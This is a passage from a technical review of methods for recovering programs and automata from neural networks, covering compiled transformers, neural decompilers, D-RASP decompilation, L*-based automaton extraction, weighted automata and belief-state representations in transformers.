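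Gupta and colleagues scored each tool by having it rank the connections in a network by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The score is the chance that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared five tools on the 16 main models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes), did poorly. A refined version that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC.

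Known circuits thus separated two tools that earlier tests could not. However, the ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because they trained until every check was perfect, and small gradients would put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. The circuits may also be inexact. When the team set components to zero instead of swapping their states, some components outside the circuit also affected the output, although many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

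The models are also few and very small, and each runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. InterpBench has too few distinct cases to train a network to locate circuits, so *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) had to add new ones.

### Putting an algorithm into a language model

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to put a known algorithm inside a real language model, GPT-2-large. They compiled three programs into transformers: one adds whole numbers, one counts x's, and one checks that each type of bracket balances separately. They then trained GPT-2 on each task, with an added loss term so that a linear map could recover the compiled transformer's residual stream from GPT-2's. Another loss term kept GPT-2's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original.

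The new models scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, where GPT-2 had scored almost nothing. Plain fine-tuning did slightly better on all three, but the injected algorithm lets researchers read the program's variables out of the residual stream. Adding noise to the part that holds these variables hurt performance much more than noise in random directions, so the model uses them.

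If GPT-2 were really running the algorithms, it should also handle unfamiliar inputs that the compiled programs can. On bracket strings three times as long as those in training, the injected model scored 98.5%, compared with 88.6% after plain fine-tuning. On four-digit sums it scored 0.9%, compared with 6.6%, and on longer counting problems both models scored below 4%. Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that the model doesn't seem to represent the program's variables on inputs far from its training data. The known answer is therefore dependable only on inputs close to the training data, so anyone who uses these models to test a tool has to use such inputs.

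### Models that read programs out of weights

Compilers can produce many matching pairs of programs and weights, so researchers can train a network to undo the compilation. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. They then trained a transformer that reads the weight matrices one by one and outputs the program.

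The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original program. In one case its formula differed from the original's only for negative numbers, which couldn't occur because the variable was a count. The paper also reports that 30% were exact in an easier test, where the decompiler was given the correct program up to the token it had to predict next. Only 41% of the programs in that test were equivalent, perhaps because the decompiler's input didn't include its own earlier choices, so it couldn't stay consistent with them.

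The 73% may overstate how well the decompiler handles new programs. In a sample of the data, about 60% of programs gave the same outputs as some other program, so many of the test programs probably behaved like ones in the training data. Langosco and colleagues also trained a decompiler on random programs that year, and Thurnherr and Scheurer object that the random programs in both projects are often hard to make sense of and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. Thurnherr and Riesen say that it can take a person some minutes to work out what one of their short programs does. Their decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles.

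A more basic reason to doubt that this success would carry over to learned weights is that a decompiler can score well by learning to recognize Tracr's building blocks, which trained networks don't contain. Tracr builds every network from the same small library of blocks and gives every variable its own dimensions. In a trained network, the weights are dense and several variables may share the same dimensions.

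Goworek and colleagues give some idea of how large the gap is. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The researchers also trained networks on three games by ordinary reinforcement learning and showed the weights to Astra. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand there and do nothing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the models could use Python to analyse the written network but had no tools for the trained ones. Still, Astra mostly missed the rules of the game, and a person can see where the holes are from a simple heatmap of the first layer.

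One remedy is to train a decompiler on networks with more realistic weights, but that requires many such networks whose programs are known. Each InterpBench model took roughly one to eight hours to train on one graphics processor. Even at one hour each, training 533,000 of them on that processor would take about 60 years. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for such a collection by extracting programs directly from transformers trained in the ordinary way.

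## Recovering a program from a trained transformer

Researchers can recover a program from a trained transformer in two ways. They can restrict the network before training so that whatever it learns converts directly into code, or they can train an ordinary transformer and decompile it afterwards. The restrictions make the program easy to extract, but they make the network harder to train and don't help with a model that already exists.

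### Transformers that convert directly into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed a transformer in which every part corresponds to a piece of Python code. Like the networks that Tracr compiles, it keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its result to a new variable. For each value of the query, a rule gives one matching value of the key. The head copies the value variable from the nearest position whose key matches, or from the start token if none does. Other heads count the matching positions instead. An MLP layer reads two variables and looks up its output in a table.

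One of these networks learned a task in which letters and numbers alternate and the input ends with a letter. The network has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier, so the answer for a1b2a is 1. The extracted program uses two heads, and the first one fills in the bottom row of this table:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
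| Symbol before it | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |

The other head works at the last position, where the symbol is a. It finds an earlier position whose preceding symbol was also a, in this case position 2, and copies the 1 from there. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head and have also found it in real language models. The code is easy to follow, but it lists the positions one at a time (position 4 reads from position 3, position 5 from position 4, and so on). It therefore has no rule for inputs longer than the ten symbols allowed in training.

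Ordinary training adjusts numbers gradually, so it can't directly make an all-or-nothing choice such as which variable a head reads. Friedman and colleagues therefore learn a probability for each option. During training, the head uses a mixture of the options with random weights. A setting called the temperature controls how even the mixture is, and lowering it step by step pushes each mixture towards a single option. After training, they keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the result to Python.

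Friedman and colleagues tested the method on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. The best programs scored above 99% on five tasks, 98.4% on another, and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, standard transformers did better on most tasks, and in the hardest setting they led by more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many tasks they can write a perfect program of the same kind by hand. The restrictions didn't always reduce accuracy. At labeling names in news articles, the best program had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, and a standard transformer scored 70.5.

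A program written in Python can still be hard to understand. One program for sorting up to eight symbols has about 300 lines and relies on heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when the network is filling the first places in the sorted list, and to a 4 when it is filling later ones.

For *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these networks and studied some of the programs closely. Their best program for counting how often each symbol occurs got every sampled test input right. But a solver, which searches for inputs that break a specification, found that the program returned 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. They could see from the code that the program counted the seven copies correctly but didn't have 7 among its output labels, because no training example had that answer. They added examples with larger counts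 and retrained five networks, which then got all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols right.

Reading the code helped much less with the task of ranking symbols by frequency. The best program got 82.9% of the individual symbols right but only 16.5% of the complete answers. Lee and colleagues examined two programs for this task, each with more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. They could trace particular errors but did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either program. In one error, a head counted the 4s correctly, but the final layer used this count in a way that favoured a wrong answer.

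A network can lose most of its accuracy when its mixtures become definite choices. At one point in training, a network for adding numbers got 90.5% of sums right while still using mixtures, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2% right.

### Getting formulas instead of tables

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which is restricted so that researchers can extract formulas from it. Every variable in its residual stream is a single number. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and each small MLP combines two numbers into one. After training, the researchers check whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always copying from the previous position. They use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits each MLP's inputs and outputs.

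One network learned to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Writing x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57·(x − 0.41)·(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56·v + 0.17·x + 0.17·y

The task is hard to recognize from these numbers, but multiplying out gives x + y − 2xy, apart from small rounding errors. This expression is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

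The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They scored between 67% and 99% on three others and 2% on the last. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, such as recognizing palindromes. They also acknowledge that the architecture loses some expressive power, since it may need more layers to combine information from many positions as the input grows.

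To return the larger of two numbers, the network learned y + ReLU(x − y), the same formula as the earlier ReLU(a − b) + b. When the researchers removed the MLPs and retrained the network, it learned an attention head that finds the larger number and copies it. The restrictions therefore influence which algorithm a network learns, so a program from a restricted transformer may not describe how an ordinary one does the same task.

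### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues take transformers built like GPT-2 and trained by standard methods, and first rewrite each one as a program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). D-RASP is a dialect of RASP whose aggregate operation uses softmax weights, as real attention does. It can express exactly the same functions as the counting language C-RASP if position variables are excluded, values are rounded, and the numbers in the program are suitably restricted.

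The translations into logic ran into trouble because they describe single dimensions of the residual stream, which often mean nothing to a reader. D-RASP avoids this by following information from the point where it enters the network. Only two things enter: which token stands at each position, and the number of that position. The residual stream therefore starts as

E·token + P·pos

Here `token` is a list with a 1 for the token present and a 0 for every other token, and `pos` does the same for positions. The matrices E and P contain the vectors the model learned for each token and each position.

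An attention head applies a query matrix Q at position i and a key matrix K at position j, and compares the results. Since both vectors are sums of a token part and a position part, the score is a sum of four terms. The term that compares tokens with tokens is

token(i)ᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKE) · token(j)

The product in brackets is a table with one row and one column per token, and each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another. Even if the model uses 256 dimensions internally, the table for a 26-letter alphabet has only 26 rows and columns, plus a few for special tokens. The other three terms give similar tables for tokens and positions.

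The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions. Each becomes a new variable in the program. In the next layer, every head averages every existing variable, so each variable corresponds to one path through the network, such as "token, then head 3 of layer 1, then head 2 of layer 2". An MLP isn't linear, so its output can't be split like this and becomes one additional variable.

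The program grows very quickly with depth. Each head needs one line for every pair of variables it could compare and one line for every variable it averages, and each MLP needs one line. With four heads and two input variables, the first layer takes 4 × (2² + 2) + 1 = 25 lines.

| Layer | Variables available to its heads | Lines for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 11 | 529 |
| 3 | 56 | 12,769 |
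| 4 | 281 | 316,969 |

After the fourth layer there are 1,406 variables. Each needs a line that converts it into scores for the possible outputs, and two more lines complete the program. The whole program has 331,700 lines for four layers, compared with 38 for one.

Huang and colleagues report larger figures for the same two model sizes, 16,201,616 and 56 lines. They count the lines after splitting each MLP into several single-input MLPs. These are easier to interpret, but the split is an approximation, and it makes the number of variables grow tenfold per layer instead of about fivefold.

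Layer normalization is a further obstacle because it rescales a vector by an amount that depends on all the variables at once, so the paths no longer separate. The translation assumes that dividing by a constant would work equally well, and the proof of exactness holds only if this change makes no difference. In practice, the researchers fit the constants and check whether the altered model still gives nearly the same answers as the original, so the exact translation is of the altered model.

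### From millions of lines to three

Huang and colleagues then simplify by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection in the model. Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through the connection with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. An optimization procedure closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's, and the researchers then delete everything behind a closed gate. They prune in stages, so they never have to write out the whole program. They start with connections between whole heads and layers, then prune the paths that run through the remaining connections, and finally the pairs of variables that each head compares.

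They then try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. For example, a table with large values only on the diagonal becomes `k==q`, which means "attend where the key equals the query". In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLP operations. For the rest, a person has to look at a heatmap of the table or at a sample of the MLP's inputs and outputs.

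Their simplest example is a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string. Both the one-layer version and the four-layer version reduce to the same three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that the head attends equally to all the tokens so far. The variable `a1` therefore holds each token's share of the input. The second line gives each letter a score of 10,000 times its share and gives special tokens a score of zero. The third line turns the scores into probabilities.

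For the word "banana", the model receives a start token, the six letters and a separator, and has to answer at the separator:

| Token | a | n | b | start | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the input | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Score | 3,750 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax gives almost all the probability to a. The program also works on much longer strings. In a string of 150 letters, a one-letter lead puts the leading letter 10,000/152, or about 66, points ahead of the runner-up, which makes it about e⁶⁶ times as likely.

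Nobody would learn much from the exact translation's 331,700 lines. Deleting almost all of them made the program readable but no longer exact. The translation still mattered because it determined what the remaining lines are about. The one surviving variable in the D-RASP program is a list of letter shares, whereas pruning the original network would have left a diagram of connected heads that somebody still had to interpret. Monke and colleagues kept their exact trees alongside the summaries, but here the simplified program replaces the exact one.

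### Length generalization and short programs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a conjecture about length generalization, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than those seen in training. Earlier researchers had proposed that transformers have this ability on tasks with a short RASP program. The three-line program shows why this is plausible. It never uses the position variable, so nothing in it depends on the string's length. A network that had memorized a separate rule for each position would have no rules for positions beyond those seen in training.

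They trained small models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the model that generalized best. They counted a model as decompiled if the method found a program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program's output matches the model's at every position that counts towards the answer.

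| Best model for each task | Generalized and decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalized were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The addition model got only half the sums right even at the lengths it was trained on, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of length. Still, decompilation worked for most of the best models that generalized and for none of those that didn't.

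Several of the programs use algorithms that researchers had already proposed. A model that copies strings that have no repeated symbols uses an induction head, like the restricted network that Friedman and colleagues trained, but its rule for finding the preceding symbol is the primitive `k==q-1`, which covers every position. A model that sorts numbers looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written.

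Another model handles brackets nested up to four deep. The averages give it only shares, but tracking depth requires counts. The start token occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit, as it does in Tracr's method of counting. The model allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the start token's share. No primitive matched the MLP that applies this rule, so the researchers inferred the rule from examples of the MLP's inputs and outputs.

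Length generalization and short programs tend to go together, but neither guaranteed the other when Huang and colleagues varied the random seed. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they trained ten models, changing only the seed. On finding the most frequent letter, all ten generalized and gave the same program. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols appears more than once, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the more common bit in each, none generalized, yet two could be decompiled.

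### What a 90% match leaves open

Huang and colleagues say that they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It allows the program to disagree with the model on up to one input in ten, whichever inputs those are. Most programs do better, with an average match of 95% after all the steps. But the threshold applies before the primitives go in. Adding them makes two of the published programs tidier but lowers their match with the model below the threshold, from 92% to 80% in one and from 94% to 86% in the other.

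Even a small disagreement between a program and its model can matter. The three-line program from the one-layer model matches the model on 99% of inputs and finds the most frequent letter essentially every time. The model is right on 98.4% of the longest inputs, so most of the disagreements are probably the model's mistakes. Someone who only wants to know the model's general method can ignore them, but a safety engineer who wants to know when the model will fail would learn nothing about them from the program.

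Match accuracy is also estimated from random samples, which can miss rare failures. One of the counting networks that Lee and colleagues trained was wrong on only 42 of its 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000. They could check every input because the inputs were short. Their solver took about 100 minutes to check a program for a related counting task at one input length, and had not finished after eight hours when the inputs were one token longer. Trying every input is infeasible for strings of up to 150 letters.

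The number of lines can also be a misleading measure of how easy a program is to understand. One program that copies strings made from 16 different symbols has nine lines, but one of its variables has a separate entry for every combination of three tokens. That is at least 4,096 entries, so the table that compares two such variables has more than 16 million. A person can see in a heatmap that the table follows a simple rule. Without that rule, the program would be just as short, but nobody could understand it.

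### When no program comes out

Huang and colleagues argue that a model which doesn't generalize probably relies on messy heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They therefore regard a failed decompilation as a scientific result about the model, not a failure of their method.

The researchers have some evidence for this. They tested whether decompilation failed only because the program had to reproduce the models' erratic answers on long inputs. They took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones, and tried to decompile them using only the short inputs. This worked for three. For the other three, the match accuracy was still close to zero once layer normalization had been made linear. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original layer normalization, and most of the models that had resisted decompilation still needed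 a large share of their connections.

But the method can also miss a short program that exists, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, when layer normalization can't be made linear or an MLP can't be split. Five models for formal languages generalized perfectly but could not be decompiled because they depended on the original layer normalization. One of the five recognizes brackets nested up to three deep. This language very likely has a short program, since the models for depths two, four and twelve were all decompiled. For another of the five languages, theory predicts that no C-RASP program exists, so the failure is expected. A failed decompilation alone therefore doesn't show whether a short program exists.

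This limits how useful decompilation is for safety, because the models that are easiest to decompile already behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers would most like to understand the models that work well in testing and then break down on longer inputs, but these usually yield no program. Even for the three that could be decompiled on short inputs, the programs don't match what the models do on long ones, so they can't explain why the models break down.

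### Why not a language model?

Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. Each of their models learned a single task, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts about the world and many procedures from the same data. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe all of this. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, and they point to induction heads as a sign that it does.

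The method also faces technical obstacles. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its exact translation would have more than 10²⁶ lines by the same count as before. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it has only been shown to work on models with up to four layers. The method assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, but most newer language models represent positions differently. Layer normalization may be less of a problem than it seems, because other researchers have fine-tuned trained language models to work with a linear version and lost little performance.

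A match of 90% would also be harder to interpret. In the task of finding the most frequent letter, the possible inputs are all strings of letters up to a certain length, and a computer can sample them at random. A sorting program extracted from a language model would apply only to prompts that make the model sort, and researchers would first have to identify those prompts.

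## Extracting finite automata from networks

Researchers can recover a finite automaton from a network by running the network on well-chosen strings and recording its outputs. Recurrent networks suit this approach because their hidden state plays the same role as an automaton's current state. Decompiling a transformer, by contrast, starts from its weights.

### Learning an automaton from questions

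The standard method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a complete automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

Suppose the language is all strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's. L* begins by asking about the empty string and about each single symbol:

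| String so far | In the language? | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | even |
| a | yes | even |
| b | no | odd |
| ba | no | odd |
| bb | yes | even |

The answer for b differs from the answer for the empty string, so b must lead to a new state. L* then asks what happens after one more symbol, which adds the last two rows. Both match states it already has, so every state now has a destination for every symbol. The result is an automaton with two states, which I would draw as two circles: it starts in the accepting one, stays put on an a and switches on a b. L* submits it, and the teacher confirms that it is correct. (The names "even" and "odd" are for human readers. L* uses only the yes and no answers.)

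This was easy because the two states differ in whether they accept. For strings whose number of b's is a multiple of three, the same steps produce a wrong automaton. Both b and bb are outside the language, so L* gives them one state, and its automaton accepts only strings with no b. The teacher might answer with the counterexample bbb. L* then tests every string with an extra b appended. This turns b into bb, which is outside the language, and bb into bbb, which is inside it, so b and bb need separate states. The next automaton has the correct three states.

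### A recurrent network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy, since the network just classifies the string. Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many strings, and random testing can take a very long time to find one that the network and the automaton classify differently if such strings are rare.

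They solve this by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, beginning with just one, and treat each region as a single state. They then explore from the starting point by feeding in every symbol, while running the L* automaton on the same strings and looking for conflicts.

For example, a network might recognize strings with an even number of b's. The empty string and b both land in the single region, but the L* automaton puts them in different states. L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table, so some continuation must lead to acceptance from one state and rejection from the other. The search adds that continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network and the automaton classify either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both,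 the region was too coarse, and the search splits it. The first split is deliberately large, creating up to 1,024 regions, and each later split adds one.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. But the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network. With complicated networks, the automata may not agree in a reasonable time, so Weiss and colleagues set a time limit and keep the latest L* automaton.

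The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and the extraction recovered the target language exactly for 36 of them. For one type of recurrent network trained on languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which splits every dimension of the hidden state in half, didn't finish on the same networks within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

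The counterexamples were also useful for finding errors in the networks. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. Another network, trained to recognize balanced brackets, made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings. L* proposed automata for increasingly deep nesting, since no finite automaton can follow brackets to unlimited depth. Near the end of the run, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

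Extraction failed on the email network, however. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the run timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton. The method can therefore find a network's errors even when it does not explain how the network works.

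An automaton that matches a recurrent network on every string also tells us about the network's hidden states. If adding the same continuation to two strings leads to different outputs, the hidden states after those two strings must differ, because the network carries nothing else forward. Each state of the smallest matching automaton therefore corresponds to its own separate set of hidden states. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer, which can access the whole string at each step.

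### From states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns the states of a recurrent network into a short Python program. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible. Next, it groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. For example, if the clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5. This turns the network into a set of lookup tables, and symbolic regression then searches for short formulas that reproduce them.

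In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which take two bits to label. One bit is the current digit of the sum, and the other is the carry. According to the extracted program, the digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Adding 3 and 1, starting from the rightmost digit, gives:

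| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry in | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of the sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry out | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits of the sum, read from right to left, are 100, which is 4 in binary. Nobody had given the network this method, which people learn at school. Michaud and colleagues also used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, whose hidden states might still drift away from their clusters on very long inputs.

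Recurrent networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Whole-number labels let MIPS go beyond finite automata. For example, it can describe a running total, which can grow without limit, with the short rule "add the new number."

Some of the failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables. Others came from treating the network as a machine with discrete states. Networks that output the most frequent number so far seem to store continuous quantities, which have no clusters to label.

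### Automata that output numbers

An ordinary automaton accepts or rejects a string, whereas a language model assigns it a probability. A weighted automaton gives every string a number, called its weight. It has a starting vector with one entry per state, a matrix for each symbol and a final vector, and it multiplies them in order:

weight(ab) = start · M(a) · M(b) · final

A two-state automaton can count b's. It starts with the vector (1, 0). The matrix for a leaves the vector unchanged, the matrix for b turns (1, n) into (1, n + 1), and the final vector picks out the second entry.

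The weights can also follow other rules of arithmetic. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026) gives a two-state example in which a string's weight is the smallest total weight of any of its paths. The string ab has two possible paths, with totals of 21 and 24, so its weight is 21.

The number of states that a function needs can be read from its Hankel matrix. This matrix has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, and each entry is the function's value for the two joined together. For the number of b's, one corner looks like this:

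| | empty | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **b** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **bb** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. Every other row is also a combination of the first two, so the matrix has rank two. When the weights are ordinary numbers, the rank equals the smallest possible number of states. L* uses part of the same kind of matrix, with yes-or-no entries, and creates a state for each distinct row.

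L* is hard to extend to weighted automata in general, because the arguments that it terminates depend on the arithmetic of the weights. Ferreira and colleagues use a constraint solver to search for an automaton with n states that fits every string queried so far, and increase n if none exists. When this procedure finishes, its automaton has the fewest states possible. But it still needs a teacher to answer equivalence queries, and nobody knows how to answer these exactly and efficiently for a large neural network.

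### Fitting a weighted automaton to attention

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-step method for translating a transformer with one attention layer and no position information into a weighted automaton. The method rewrites attention as a recurrent network, then uses a Hankel matrix to fit the automaton to that network's outputs.

Attention can compute its weighted average one token at a time. The recurrence stores the average so far, f, and the logarithm of the total weight so far, g. If the next token has value v and comparing its key with the query gives the score s, its share of the new total weight is eˢ/(eᵍ + eˢ). The new average weights v by that share and f by the remainder.

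But the query comes from the last token of the string. To process "The capital of France is", the recurrence would need the query for "is" while processing "The". Agarwal and colleagues define a recurrent network as having a fixed starting state and an update that depends only on the current state and symbol. Their construction doesn't meet this definition because its starting state and update both use the final query. It gives a separate recurrence for each possible last token.

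The claim can be made to hold for such a small transformer. Without position information, the output depends only on the last token and on how often each token has occurred. A recurrent network could keep those counts, but its state would need a number for every token in the vocabulary, making it far larger than the state in the paper. In a transformer with several layers, the queries in later layers can depend on the order of all the earlier text, so counts would not be enough.

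The paper's output formula also contains a mistake. The recurrence already stores an average, but the formula divides by the total weight again. For example, if two tokens both have a score of zero and their values are 1 and 3, the recurrence correctly gives 2, but the formula then divides by the total weight of 2 and gives 1. Removing the division fixes this.

Neither problem affects the second step, because the Hankel matrix needs only outputs, which the transformer can supply directly. The algorithm fills in the matrix for string beginnings and endings up to a chosen length, approximates it with a low-rank matrix, and uses that to construct an automaton with as many states as the matrix's rank.

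This can only be an approximation in general. Consider a head that attends equally to every token and outputs the fraction of b's, much like the program that Tracr compiles in its running example. The Hankel matrix includes this corner:

| | empty | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **ba** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **baa** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

None of these rows is a linear combination of the others, and the same holds however far the pattern continues. The rank is therefore infinite, so no weighted automaton with finitely many states computes the fraction exactly for strings of every length.

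The method also requires impractically large matrices. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,001 strings of length at most one, including the empty string. The Hankel matrix for these strings has about 2.5 billion entries. The algorithm also needs another matrix of the same size for each token, adding about 125 trillion entries. Allowing beginnings and endings of two tokens would increase the first matrix alone to about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the required computation grows exponentially with length, and they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

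### Looking for a known automaton

Researchers have had more success with transformers when they already know which automaton to look for. Much of this work uses hidden Markov models, machines that move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state.

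One simple machine repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. If T(x) is the matrix of probabilities for emitting symbol x and moving between each pair of states, the belief η changes to η·T(x), rescaled so that its entries sum to one. An observer who starts with no idea of the machine's place in the cycle, and then sees two 1s, updates as follows:

| Symbols seen | Next is the 0 | Next is the 1 | Next is the random bit |
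|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on symbols from another machine with three hidden states. When an ideal observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state are plotted as points in a triangle, they form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 dimensions of the residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the map's output showed the same fractal. When they fitted the map to shuffled beliefs that no longer matched the inputs, it sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

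Shai and colleagues also found that the transformer kept information that would matter only for predicting later symbols. They used a machine with 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the transformer closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The information about later symbols was spread over several layers and was not all present in the last one.

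*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) found similar structure in six openly available language models. The researchers gave the models prompts of 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, without training them on this data. At the best layer, a linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from another sequence, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't produce this shift.

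Balcells and colleagues chose machines on which the language models already predicted well, so the results may not hold for others. A belief determines the probabilities for the next symbol, and changing those probabilities alone could account for the effect on predictions. The main model they studied typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five symbols. Its activations seem to contain more information about the hidden state than it uses to predict.

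When a machine is made of independent parts, separate beliefs about each part take far fewer numbers than one belief about all of them together. Five parts with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten. In experiments with agents that respond to each other, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found that transformers use a separate belief for each agent, and that the researchers could change one agent's belief without changing the others. This didn't work for every process they tried.

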